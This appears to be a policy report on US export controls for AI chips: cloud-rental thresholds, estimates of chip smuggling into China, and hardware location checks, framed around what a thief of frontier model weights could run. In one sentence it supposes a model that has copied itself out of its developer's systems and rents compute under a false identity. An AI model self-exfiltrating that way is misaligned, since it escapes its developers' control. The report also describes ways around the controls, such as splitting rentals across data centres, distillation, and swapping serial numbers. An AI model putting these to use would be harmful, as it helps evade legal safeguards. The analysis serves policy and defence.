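Removing the weights classification changes little for a thief, since BIS never enforced it. BIS still has some power over models, as its June order to Anthropic showed. But American companies that store closed weights abroad no longer face the prospect of having to meet the Diffusion Rule's general security standards. Some narrower requirements remain. According to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces the regulations, as of August 2026 foreign data centres seeking BIS's "validated end-user" status needed a track record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a credible plan to do so.

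### What 12 million TPP can run

Each H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The H200 computes at the same speed, so its limit is the same number of chips, though each has far more memory. The B300's TPP varies with the precision used, and the highest value counts under the export rules. Nvidia rates the chip at 13.5 to 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, depending on the server, which gives a TPP of 54,000 to 60,000 and a limit of 200 to 220 chips.

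The table shows what those chips could do with the illustrative model at 4 bits per weight. The numbers of agents are based on the earlier estimate of 0.4 to 13 agents per H100-equivalent, with a B300 counted as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Copies of the model | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 760 | 23 | 300 to 10,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 47 | 300 to 10,000 |
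| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000 | 200 to 220 | 25 to 27 | 200 to 7,000 |

A Chinese company can therefore rent enough chips in one data centre to study a stolen model, fine-tune it by the ordinary method, or run a targeted hacking campaign, all without anyone needing a licence. Even 300 agents, each taking ten hours per attempt, could try to take over a company network about 700 times a day.

At the speeds assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need nearly two years to complete a training run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the resulting model would be badly out of date by then. BIS writes that its rule keeps Chinese companies from computing power that "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order has substituted for "artificial intelligence" in government documents.) The threshold is low enough to make training a frontier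 model in one place impractical, but it is about 25 to 50 times too high to prevent anyone from running one.

BIS could lower the limit, but to stop a thief from running even one copy of the illustrative model on rented chips, it would have to set the limit below 16 H200s, or about 250,000 TPP. Data centres would then need licences to rent two servers to any Chinese customer, including universities, small companies and hospitals. BIS would have to process many applications, and a Chinese thief could still run the copy in China.

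Limiting each data centre also works better against training than against inference, because only training needs the chips to work closely together. Ten separate data centres, each just below the threshold, could together supply 7,600 H100s and run between 3,000 and 100,000 agents. Whether BIS would treat them as linked depends on how the customer and the operators set them up. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether BIS might add them together, and to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

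Splitting up the million H100-equivalents that IFP estimates Chinese companies rent abroad would take about 1,300 unlinked data centres. A thief could assemble several thousand chips this way, but China couldn't keep most of its foreign computing by splitting it up.

TPP is also a poor measure of a chip's usefulness to someone who only wants to run a model, since generating tokens depends mostly on memory. The H200 licensing rule accounts for this by limiting memory speed as well as TPP. The remote-access threshold, as Morrison Foerster describes it, is based only on processing performance, so a customer near the limit would do best to rent chips with a lot of fast memory relative to their TPP, such as the H200.

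### Openings that don't depend on the threshold

The exception for recommender systems could be large. ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's biggest recommender systems, and the chips used for them can also run language models. A customer could rent thousands of chips for an exempt purpose and use some of them for something else. BIS requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, but checking what customers run on the chips is much harder. Different workloads use power and network links in different ways, so an operator that monitored these might get some warning.

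The rule does not seem to cover data centres inside the United States. BIS describes the new restrictions as applying to exports, re-exports and transfers to overseas data centres. Renting a chip in Virginia to a Chinese company involves none of these, because the chip never leaves the country. A Chinese thief would take a very large risk by putting stolen weights in an American data centre, but Chinese companies could use the chips there for ordinary work.

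The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS clearer authority to regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House passed the current version on 12 January 2026. The bill was still moving through Congress when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* appeared at the end of July 2026. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the bill but argues that the Senate's text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

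The Act matters partly because the November rule may be open to legal challenge. In August, The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* noted that BIS built its powers around the movement of physical goods, which left it unclear whether the agency could police cloud deals. BIS presumably attached the restriction to the chips rather than the rental to address this. That approach looks fairly secure when a company is about to ship new chips, but weaker when the chips have been in Johor for two years and only the customer changes.

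Rules on customers' identity are even less settled. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. It hadn't finished the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later, and the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that stronger identity checks would follow from the Remote Access Security Act. One critic quoted in ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* predicted that Chinese users would set up umbrella companies in the United States or hide behind virtual private networks, and that honest customers might move to data centres elsewhere. The November rule's due-diligence requirement partly fills the gap for overseas data centres, but it concerns links to particular countries and does little to stop an ordinary criminal.

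The Entity List names organisations that nobody may send controlled goods to without a licence, but these organisations have long been able to avoid it by trading through subsidiaries that aren't on it. BIS wrote a rule to cover such affiliates in 2025, then suspended it for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended it (BIS, 2025). Such subsidiaries matter less for AI chips than for other goods, because the licence requirement for chips already covers any company with a Chinese parent. But that requirement doesn't stop a company in Singapore with no Chinese parent on paper from secretly acting for a Chinese customer.

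### Would a thief put stolen weights on rented chips?

Chinese developers already trust foreign data centres with valuable secrets. The Next Web cites Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese companies could legally reach Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and a developer that trains or runs an unreleased model on rented machines has to put the model's weights on them. The developer would lose money if those weights leaked, but the discovery of stolen American weights in a Malaysian data centre would expose the Chinese government's whole operation, and the American developer would learn which models to replace and which intrusion to look for.

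A data centre operator probably wouldn't notice by accident that a customer was running a stolen model. Power use and network traffic might show that the customer is running a large language model, but not whose it is. Comparing files with a digital fingerprint of the original wouldn't work if the thief had stored the weights at a different precision, because that changes the file. Recent Nvidia chips can also encrypt what is in their memory so that the operator can't read it.

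American intelligence agencies are a more serious danger to the thief. They have a better chance of getting access to a commercial data centre in a friendly country than to a guarded site in China, and after a known theft they would have a strong reason to try. The host country's government might also inspect the servers if Washington asked.

China does not need to take the risks of renting chips abroad for a fleet of up to 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it could spare that many at home. Renting becomes tempting only when the thief wants hundreds of thousands of chips, but renting that many would require a licence under the new rule and involve dozens of people outside the thief's control. A Chinese government that had stolen a model would therefore most likely keep it in China.

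The thief could use foreign chips more safely by running the stolen model at home, having it generate 100 billion tokens of worked examples, and sending only that text abroad to train a smaller student model. The student has its own weights, and training it looks like any other training run. Training a student with 30 billion weights takes about 500 H100-equivalent days, so 17 H100s could finish in a month. A cloud rule with a threshold anywhere near 12 million TPP would not cover so few chips.

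Limits on cloud access therefore work mainly by increasing the other demands on China's chips. If Chinese companies lost all one million H100-equivalents they rent abroad and moved that work home, the 3.6 million inside China would have to do about 28% more work. Chips would then be harder to spare for running a stolen model. This might not deter a government that wanted 1,000 chips for its hackers, but it would make it considerably harder to assemble 100,000.

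Two things weaken this indirect effect. First, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of its analysis. That would make sense under a threshold that hinders inference less than training, and it would keep some ordinary work abroad. Second, the training that comes home would compete mostly for China's best and most closely linked chips. A stolen model can run on lesser chips, so the thief and the laboratories would often want different hardware.

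### Thieves without their own data centres

Russia and North Korea don't have a large domestic stock of chips to reassign, so the risks of renting may be worth taking for them. Both are in Country Group D:5, and the remote-access rule applies to their companies in the same way as to Chinese ones. American sanctions also restrict business with both countries, so a careful cloud company would probably refuse a North Korean customer of any size, but such customers are hard to recognise.

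Either state could easily afford to rent the chips. At Spheron's mid-November price of $3.35 an hour for an H200, renting 760 of them costs about $61,000 a day, or $22 million a year, which is about 3% to 6% of what North Korea allegedly spends on cyber operations. If such a government used a front company with no visible link to it, the operator would have no reason to apply the threshold, and the company could rent as many chips as it could pay for.

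Controls on renting chips could in principle do much more against these thieves than against China. Denying rented chips to a state with only a few thousand of its own might prevent it from using the stolen model widely, rather than just making wide use more expensive. But for this to work, every country with chips for rent would need checks that catch front companies.

A criminal group is even harder for the rules to reach. It may have no headquarters in any country, and it can run one copy of the illustrative model on 16 rented H200s, about a fiftieth of the remote-access threshold, for $1,300 a day. Only identity checks on small customers could stop it, and criminals who can steal weights from a frontier developer can presumably get a false identity and a stolen credit card. The same would be true of a model that had copied itself out of its developer's computers, if it could get money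 and pass as a customer.

Unlike a state with its own data centres, small renters depend on a commercial operator who can switch them off within minutes of a warning. If the American developer discovered a theft quickly and could describe the model's size and structure, operators might be able to look for customers whose servers fit the description. That would take cooperation between competing companies and some willingness to inspect customers' work, neither of which the November rule requires.

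### The first effects in China

On 26 November, a week after the rule took effect, Reuters published the first detailed account of how the new limits affect Chinese developers. The report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans.

Z.ai, one of China's leading developers, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November but missed the date. One of the sources said the delay came partly from American developers' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the source thought the new chip restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

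The missed date in November is therefore weak evidence that chip controls work. The rule was only days old, and its 90-day provision doesn't apply to existing rentals until February. The safeguards account for part of the delay that had already happened, and the report doesn't explain the rest. The source said the chip rule might cause a further delay of perhaps a few months. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large.

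Moonshot AI's forecast gives a clearer indication of how much foreign compute matters. The company usually leaves about six months between major releases, and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. If progress were proportional to compute, a doubling of the gap would imply that about half of Moonshot's compute is abroad. Under Greenblatt's formula, in which progress depends less steeply on compute, the share would be almost four-fifths. Both calculations are crude, and the forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule doesn't impose. Moonshot also has an interest in how severe the controls appear, though it isn't obvious whether it would benefit from overstating or understating their effect.

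The rental market has reacted faster than the laboratories. AIAIAI.FYI reported on 5 December that SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This 7% fall is what one would expect if large Chinese customers were leaving, though it could have other causes. The lower price also makes chips slightly cheaper for anyone who rents below the threshold or under a false name.

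The measures against distillation give laboratories more reason to steal weights, because they don't affect anyone who has a stolen copy. A laboratory in Z.ai's position, short of both rented chips and answers from American models to train on, could use stolen weights and a few thousand chips at home to generate all the training text it wanted.

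## How many chips are smuggled, and can that be stopped?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling investigators have detected. Even the lowest figure is more than a thousand times the computing power needed for a targeted hacking campaign with a stolen model.

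### Three estimates with a shared ancestor

The first careful estimate came from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk then made an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates both years and compares its results with the other two.

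| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |

CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, which order large numbers of chips directly from the makers and pass on some of them. CNAS took the number of such companies and the size of their orders from press reports where it could. It also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. If the sellers' stock claims were true, they had about 100,000 H100s in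 total.

The estimates agree less independently than the table suggests, because ChinaTalk projected CNAS's figure forward and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. Epoch AI did add a second approach, which starts from indictments and investigative journalism:

smuggled chips ≈ (alleged chips × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling that investigators detect

The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and estimated that about 530,000 were smuggled in total. This is roughly consistent with 130,000 of the alleged total having reached China. The same 130,000 would imply 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, or about 160,000 at 80%, and Epoch AI considers both rates possible.

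The borrowed approach multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives 700,000 chips. Combining the two approaches gives the central estimate of 660,000.

Almost 90% of the alleged total comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. The main defendant in the Super Micro case has not yet stood trial, and Nvidia disputes that chips are missing in the Megaspeed case.

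Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on informants. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference would buy about 95,000 chips at the roughly $34,000 per chip that Megaspeed paid Nvidia's suppliers.

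SemiAnalysis thinks the flow is larger. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about 1.2 million chips if they were all H100s, and newer chips would supply more compute for the same power. The total presumably includes much of 2026, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's estimate.

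The public part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence is again customs data. Servers that reach China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only servers with AI chips cost that much. They count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. If all of it were eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, that would be 220,000 chips, close to the estimated pace of 2025. Some of it must be ordinary servers, which fall under the same customs code. But they believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, which this figure would miss. SemiAnalysis sells the private data behind its total, so outsiders can't check most of it.

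### False end users and dummy servers

Smuggling typically starts when a company in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand places an ordinary order for servers and declares that it will use them itself. The company may be a shell with no data centre, or a working cloud company that installs part of the order and sends the rest to China. CNAS reports that Chinese sellers work with several distributors at once and sometimes label shipments as tea or toys. Selling the chips inside China breaks no Chinese law, and one distributor quoted in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a Financial Times investigation from July 2025, compared the trade to a seafood market.

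Inspections abroad don't always catch smuggling. Gregory Allen, a policy researcher, told a House committee in 2025 that smugglers who heard of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines.

Prosecutors describe the same trick in the Super Micro case, the largest so far. In March 2026, they charged three people linked to the American server maker, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Surveillance footage allegedly shows the contractor Ting-Wei Sun and another man removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on dummy servers (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

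Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment specifically describes $510 million worth of servers reaching China in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers ordered went there. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) names the reported buyer as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Running everything OBON bought would have taken more than 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total, so a supplier could have noticed the problem without a site visit.

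Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges. Patel reports that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November to March 2027. In May, Taiwanese prosecutors searched 12 locations and detained three people suspected of smuggling Super Micro servers, according to *From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026).

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is harder to judge because much of its business was legal. The Singapore company bought Nvidia servers, put them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Between 2023 and November 2025 it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, for $4.6 billion.

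According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but couldn't find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but didn't say how many were there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

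Two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments to China of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion. It isn't clear how many of these chips, if any, Megaspeed bought.

On 23 November 2026, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. They now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but doesn't say that any took place. The listing stops new purchases but doesn't recover any chips.

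The Commerce Department was slow to blacklist Megaspeed. Its inquiry began in 2024, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site with Singaporean officials that June. The listing came 17 months later. Press reports summarised in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) say that Commerce paused the inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed the listing for months while other officials pressed for it. Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has since taken over a criminal investigation.

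### Fifty-six chips for universities

Smaller deals turn up in public records. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, analysed Chinese government records, corporate data and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips came through companies without credentials, as small items in contracts worth millions. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025.

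These amounts are tiny compared with the Super Micro case. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents, so it almost certainly missed most of the trade. But 56 chips in one place would be enough to run the illustrative model, even if they were H100s and the weights stayed at 8 bits, so a purchase too small to affect China's total compute can still let a thief run a stolen frontier model.

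### Traces of Blackwell in Chinese models

Published model weights can show which chips a developer used. Before training, a program fills the weights with pseudo-random numbers determined by a starting number called a seed. The chip divides this task among its processor cores, so the same seed produces a different arrangement of these numbers on a chip with a different number of cores. Training changes the weights but leaves a faint trace of the starting values.

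Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026, used this to test Chinese models. The group tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout and measured how well each matched the published weights. Six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have 148 or 152 cores. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

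The matches are too strong to be chance. Sigma measures how far a result stands above random variation, and the best accidental match in a search of this size should reach about 8 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Specially configured AMD chips could in theory leave the same trace, but Unemployment Labs ruled them out for one model and considers them very unlikely for the other five. AMD's chips also need a licence for export to China.

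So it is nearly certain that these developers used restricted chips to create the initial weights, and very likely that they trained the models on them too. The weights don't show where the chips were, because they would look the same if a company had rented Blackwells in Malaysia, which Chinese companies could legally do until 19 November. For Moonshot, there is some separate evidence in Chinese financing filings, cited by Grunewald, which state that the company rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner is apparently a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings.

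Unemployment Labs estimates that each training run used about 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. Three thousand Blackwells are equivalent to about 7,500 H100s, less than 2% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025. Smuggling on that scale could therefore have supplied all these runs, though it may not have supplied any of them.

### How large a leak does a thief need?

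The table below shows how long smugglers would take to bring in enough chips for each of several uses at about 1,300 H100-equivalents a day, Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025. The last two columns show how long they would take if enforcement stopped 90% or 99% of that flow. All the times are minimums because they assume that the thief gets every smuggled chip.

| Use of the stolen model | H100-equivalents | At the 2025 pace | 90% stopped | 99% stopped |
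|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, on H200s | 16 | 18 minutes | 3 hours | 29 hours |
| Targeted hacking, upper estimate | 250 | 5 hours | 2 days | 19 days |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning, upper estimate | 22,000 | 17 days | 5½ months | 4½ years |
| A very large fleet of agents | 100,000 | 2½ months | 2 years | 21 years |
| AI research on OpenAI's scale in 2025 | 850,000 | 21 months | 18 years | 177 years |

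No enforcement agency is likely to stop 99% of a trade in goods that fit in a crate. Even if one did, a thief could get enough chips for a hacking campaign within weeks. CNAS cites a smuggler's order for 2,400 H100s at $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, 250 chips would cost $12.5 million, which wouldn't deter a state.

A fleet of 100,000 chips is harder to hide. At $50,000 each, the chips would cost $5 billion, twice the amount in the Super Micro case, and the buyer would have to keep orders, freight and payments going for months. Flows of this size show up in customs statistics, and the chips need more power than the supposed data centres have. But this visibility hasn't been enough to stop them. Megaspeed reportedly imported 136,000 chips, and investigators had been watching it since 2024.

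China has enough chips at home for the smaller uses, so stopping smuggling would matter mainly for the larger ones. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States stopped smuggling, enforced its rules on remote access and ended H200 licences, the compute installed in the United States would be 12 times what Chinese firms have access to in 2027, compared with six times otherwise. Smuggling accounts for only part of that difference.

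Smuggling to Russia or North Korea, which have few chips of their own, matters most for the smaller uses. Two smuggled servers with eight H200s each can run the illustrative model, and the operator would avoid the risks of renting.

### More money and better records

BIS has few resources to stop smuggling. Its budget was $191 million in 2025, and it spent about $55 million a year on enforcing export controls. By comparison, CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals. CNAS urged Congress to grant the $313 million that the White House had requested for BIS's 2026 budget. Lohn told the congressional commission in April 2026 that BIS had been underfunded and that preventing even a small fraction of the illicit shipments would justify more funding.

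Enforcement can bring in more money than it costs. Kumar and Sahu put BIS's penalties for smuggling semiconductor technology to China at nearly $420 million over the 12 months to June 2026, more than twice the agency's 2025 budget. Fines work against companies that have assets and expect to stay in business, but a shell company set up for one order can disappear. If the reports about Megaspeed are right, something other than a shortage of investigators delayed that case in its final months.

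CNAS also wants BIS to require a notification whenever someone exports, re-exports or resells a controlled chip. Smugglers would lie, but each false notification would name a company that investigators could visit when chips went missing. A further proposal would reward informants with a share of the penalty, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does in financial fraud cases. Rewards are more likely to expose an operation that moves tens of thousands of chips than a government intelligence service that buys two servers, because the larger operation involves many more people who might want the money.

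### Chips that report where they are

Location verification would let a chip's owner prove that it isn't in China. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer without extracting the chip's key and putting it in another device.

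CNAS thinks chip designers could verify chips' location through software, and that BIS could already make regular proof of location a condition of export licences. The Chip Security Act, a 2025 bill from Representatives Bill Foster and Bill Huizenga, would have chips report their location. Lohn accepts that such checks burden American chip designers and can be circumvented, but he thinks the chips are valuable enough to justify some sacrifices.

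With regular location checks, the dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 chips need not have lasted a year, because Nvidia could have seen which chips were responding from Malaysia and which had stopped responding. Dummy servers with copied serial numbers would have failed the checks because they lack the real chips' cryptographic keys.

Location checks don't switch anything off, however. A chip that reaches China can keep working without responding to the checks, and the only penalty falls on the company that bought it. That would deter a cloud company that wants to buy more chips next year, but it would do little to stop a thief who needs a front company only once, because the chips may already be running the stolen model by the time they miss a check.

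### Chips that need a renewable licence

A stricter design would make the chip stop, or run very slowly, unless it regularly received a new code signed by the manufacturer or a government. This is the only proposed remedy that could take compute away from a thief after the chips had arrived. If each code lasted a month, smuggled chips would become useless within that time.

But the mechanism must be built into the hardware to be hard to remove, so it would cover only new generations of chips. The millions of H100-equivalents China already has would keep running for years, and the smaller uses of a stolen model need very few of them. A government with good laboratories might also defeat the mechanism on some new chips, and it would need to do so on only 16.

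Honest customers would bear most of the risk. A fault in the licensing system could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers, and anyone who stole the signing keys could shut down data centres or license smuggled chips. Foreign governments might hesitate to build on hardware that the US government can turn off, and Huawei would readily sell them an alternative. Longer licences would partly help by giving people time to repair a fault before chips stop, but they would also give a thief more time.

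### Nvidia's case against tighter controls

Nvidia long denied that there was a problem. It told the Financial Times in 2025 that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition" because it provides support only for authorised products. Sun's guilty plea makes the first claim very hard to maintain. The second has some merit for a data centre with 50,000 chips, where parts fail every day, but less for someone running two servers, who can keep a third for spares.

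According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argues that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, while sales keep China dependent on American ones. But China seems to want self-reliance whether or not America sells it chips, which weakens his argument. Kumar and Sahu report that in January 2026, after the United States had allowed H200 sales, the Chinese government told customs agents to block the chips and told companies not to buy them unless necessary. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since December 2025.

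A better objection is that each new restriction creates customers for smugglers. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains the rise in smuggling from 2024 to 2025. After the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, dealers sold roughly 24,000 banned chips, worth more than $1 billion, in about three months. Many were Blackwells, so their combined calculating speed matched that of about 44,000 H100s, as much as China had been getting from H20s in an average quarter.

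The H20 restriction greatly reduced China's capacity to run models, including stolen ones, even though smuggling replaced the lost calculating speed. China had been importing about 300,000 H20s every three months, each of which generates tokens faster than an H100, and smuggled chips fell far short of replacing that capacity.

The November rule may also reduce the supply of chips to smugglers. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and say that Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. If most smuggled chips come from the United States, as Nanos and colleagues believe, stopping these shipments will close only the smaller route.

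## Which other governments must cooperate, and do they?

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them, using machines from the Netherlands and Japan and memory mainly from South Korea. These four governments can slow China's own chip production, though the effect takes years. Malaysia, Singapore and other countries whose data centres serve Chinese customers can affect within weeks or months how many chips China rents or smuggles.

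### Tools, factories and memory

| Government | What its companies supply | Main controls | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Machines that print circuits | Best machines kept out of China since 2019, licences for others since 2023 | Older machines, parts, repairs |
| Japan | Machines that coat, etch and clean wafers | Licences for 23 kinds of tool since 2023 | Older tools, parts, repairs |
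| Taiwan | Fabrication of the chips | US rules on who may order advanced chips | Front companies, simpler designs |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | US rule of December 2024 | Stockpiled and smuggled memory |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and cost more than $100 million each. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to block their sale to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which would otherwise have received its first one in 2019. The Dutch government still blocks these sales. In an April 2026 report, the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party says this is why China still can't mass-produce 5-nanometre chips, the generation that includes the H100.

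Controls on ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines came later and cover less. A factory can make 7-nanometre chips with the better DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times. The Dutch government began requiring export licences for the newer models in September 2023 and added two older ones a year later. Chinese companies bought heavily in the meantime, and China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024.

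Japan's licensing rules took effect in July 2023. Dutch and Japanese rules leave more room for repairs than American ones do. Since 2022, the United States has barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants without a licence, even if they only fix a machine. Dutch and Japanese engineers follow their own governments' rules instead.

Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted customers in June 2025, but the United States sets the detailed checks on who may order AI chips. The United States also imposes the main restriction on South Korean memory chips.

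### What China could still buy in April

Most of the ways around export controls that the House Select Committee on the CCP describes are legal. Many important chipmaking tools are restricted for only some Chinese chipmakers, so a supplier can ship the same machine to another plant in China. Chinese buyers spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the big foreign toolmakers, including ASML, Tokyo Electron and three American companies. Five Chinese firms already under US restrictions were among these suppliers' top customers between 2022 and 2024.

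Controls on named companies can also lag behind construction. Huali Microelectronics is preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai, but when the report appeared, neither the United States nor its allies had restricted the plant. The plant may already have all the tools it needs by the time these governments agree that it is advanced.

Machines already in China are even harder to control. The report cites a December 2025 Financial Times article on Chinese plants that used second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to keep making 7-nanometre chips. US officials need China's permission to see where a machine ended up. Getting it can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort the officials.

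Chinese chip designers could also still use allied factories. A designer that BIS had not yet approved could order chips made on a 14- or 16-nanometre process if the chips had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if they had no HBM and stayed below another limit. The committee argues that chips designed to fit these exceptions could still exceed US performance limits. The November rule has since left such designers fewer ways to avoid the checks.

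China could also buy finished chips, including H200s under licence and Nvidia's L20 and L2, which fall just below the limits. The committee expected more than 400,000 H200s to reach leading Chinese firms, about ten times as many as Grunewald later estimated had arrived.

The committee wants tighter controls, and its case depends on China still needing foreign suppliers. It repeats a US estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI's figure is four times as high. The committee is more reliable on what the rules permit than on how little China can make.

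### How much these gaps are worth to a thief

According to Epoch AI's figures, about a third of the AI chips that Huawei will make this year use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and those chips account for roughly two-fifths of the computing power of Huawei's output this year. If South Korea and the United States had kept that memory out of China, Huawei might have finished some of those chips with slower Chinese memory, but they would have generated tokens more slowly.

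Fabrication matters even more. The dies that Huawei got from TSMC through a front company had more total computing power than all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

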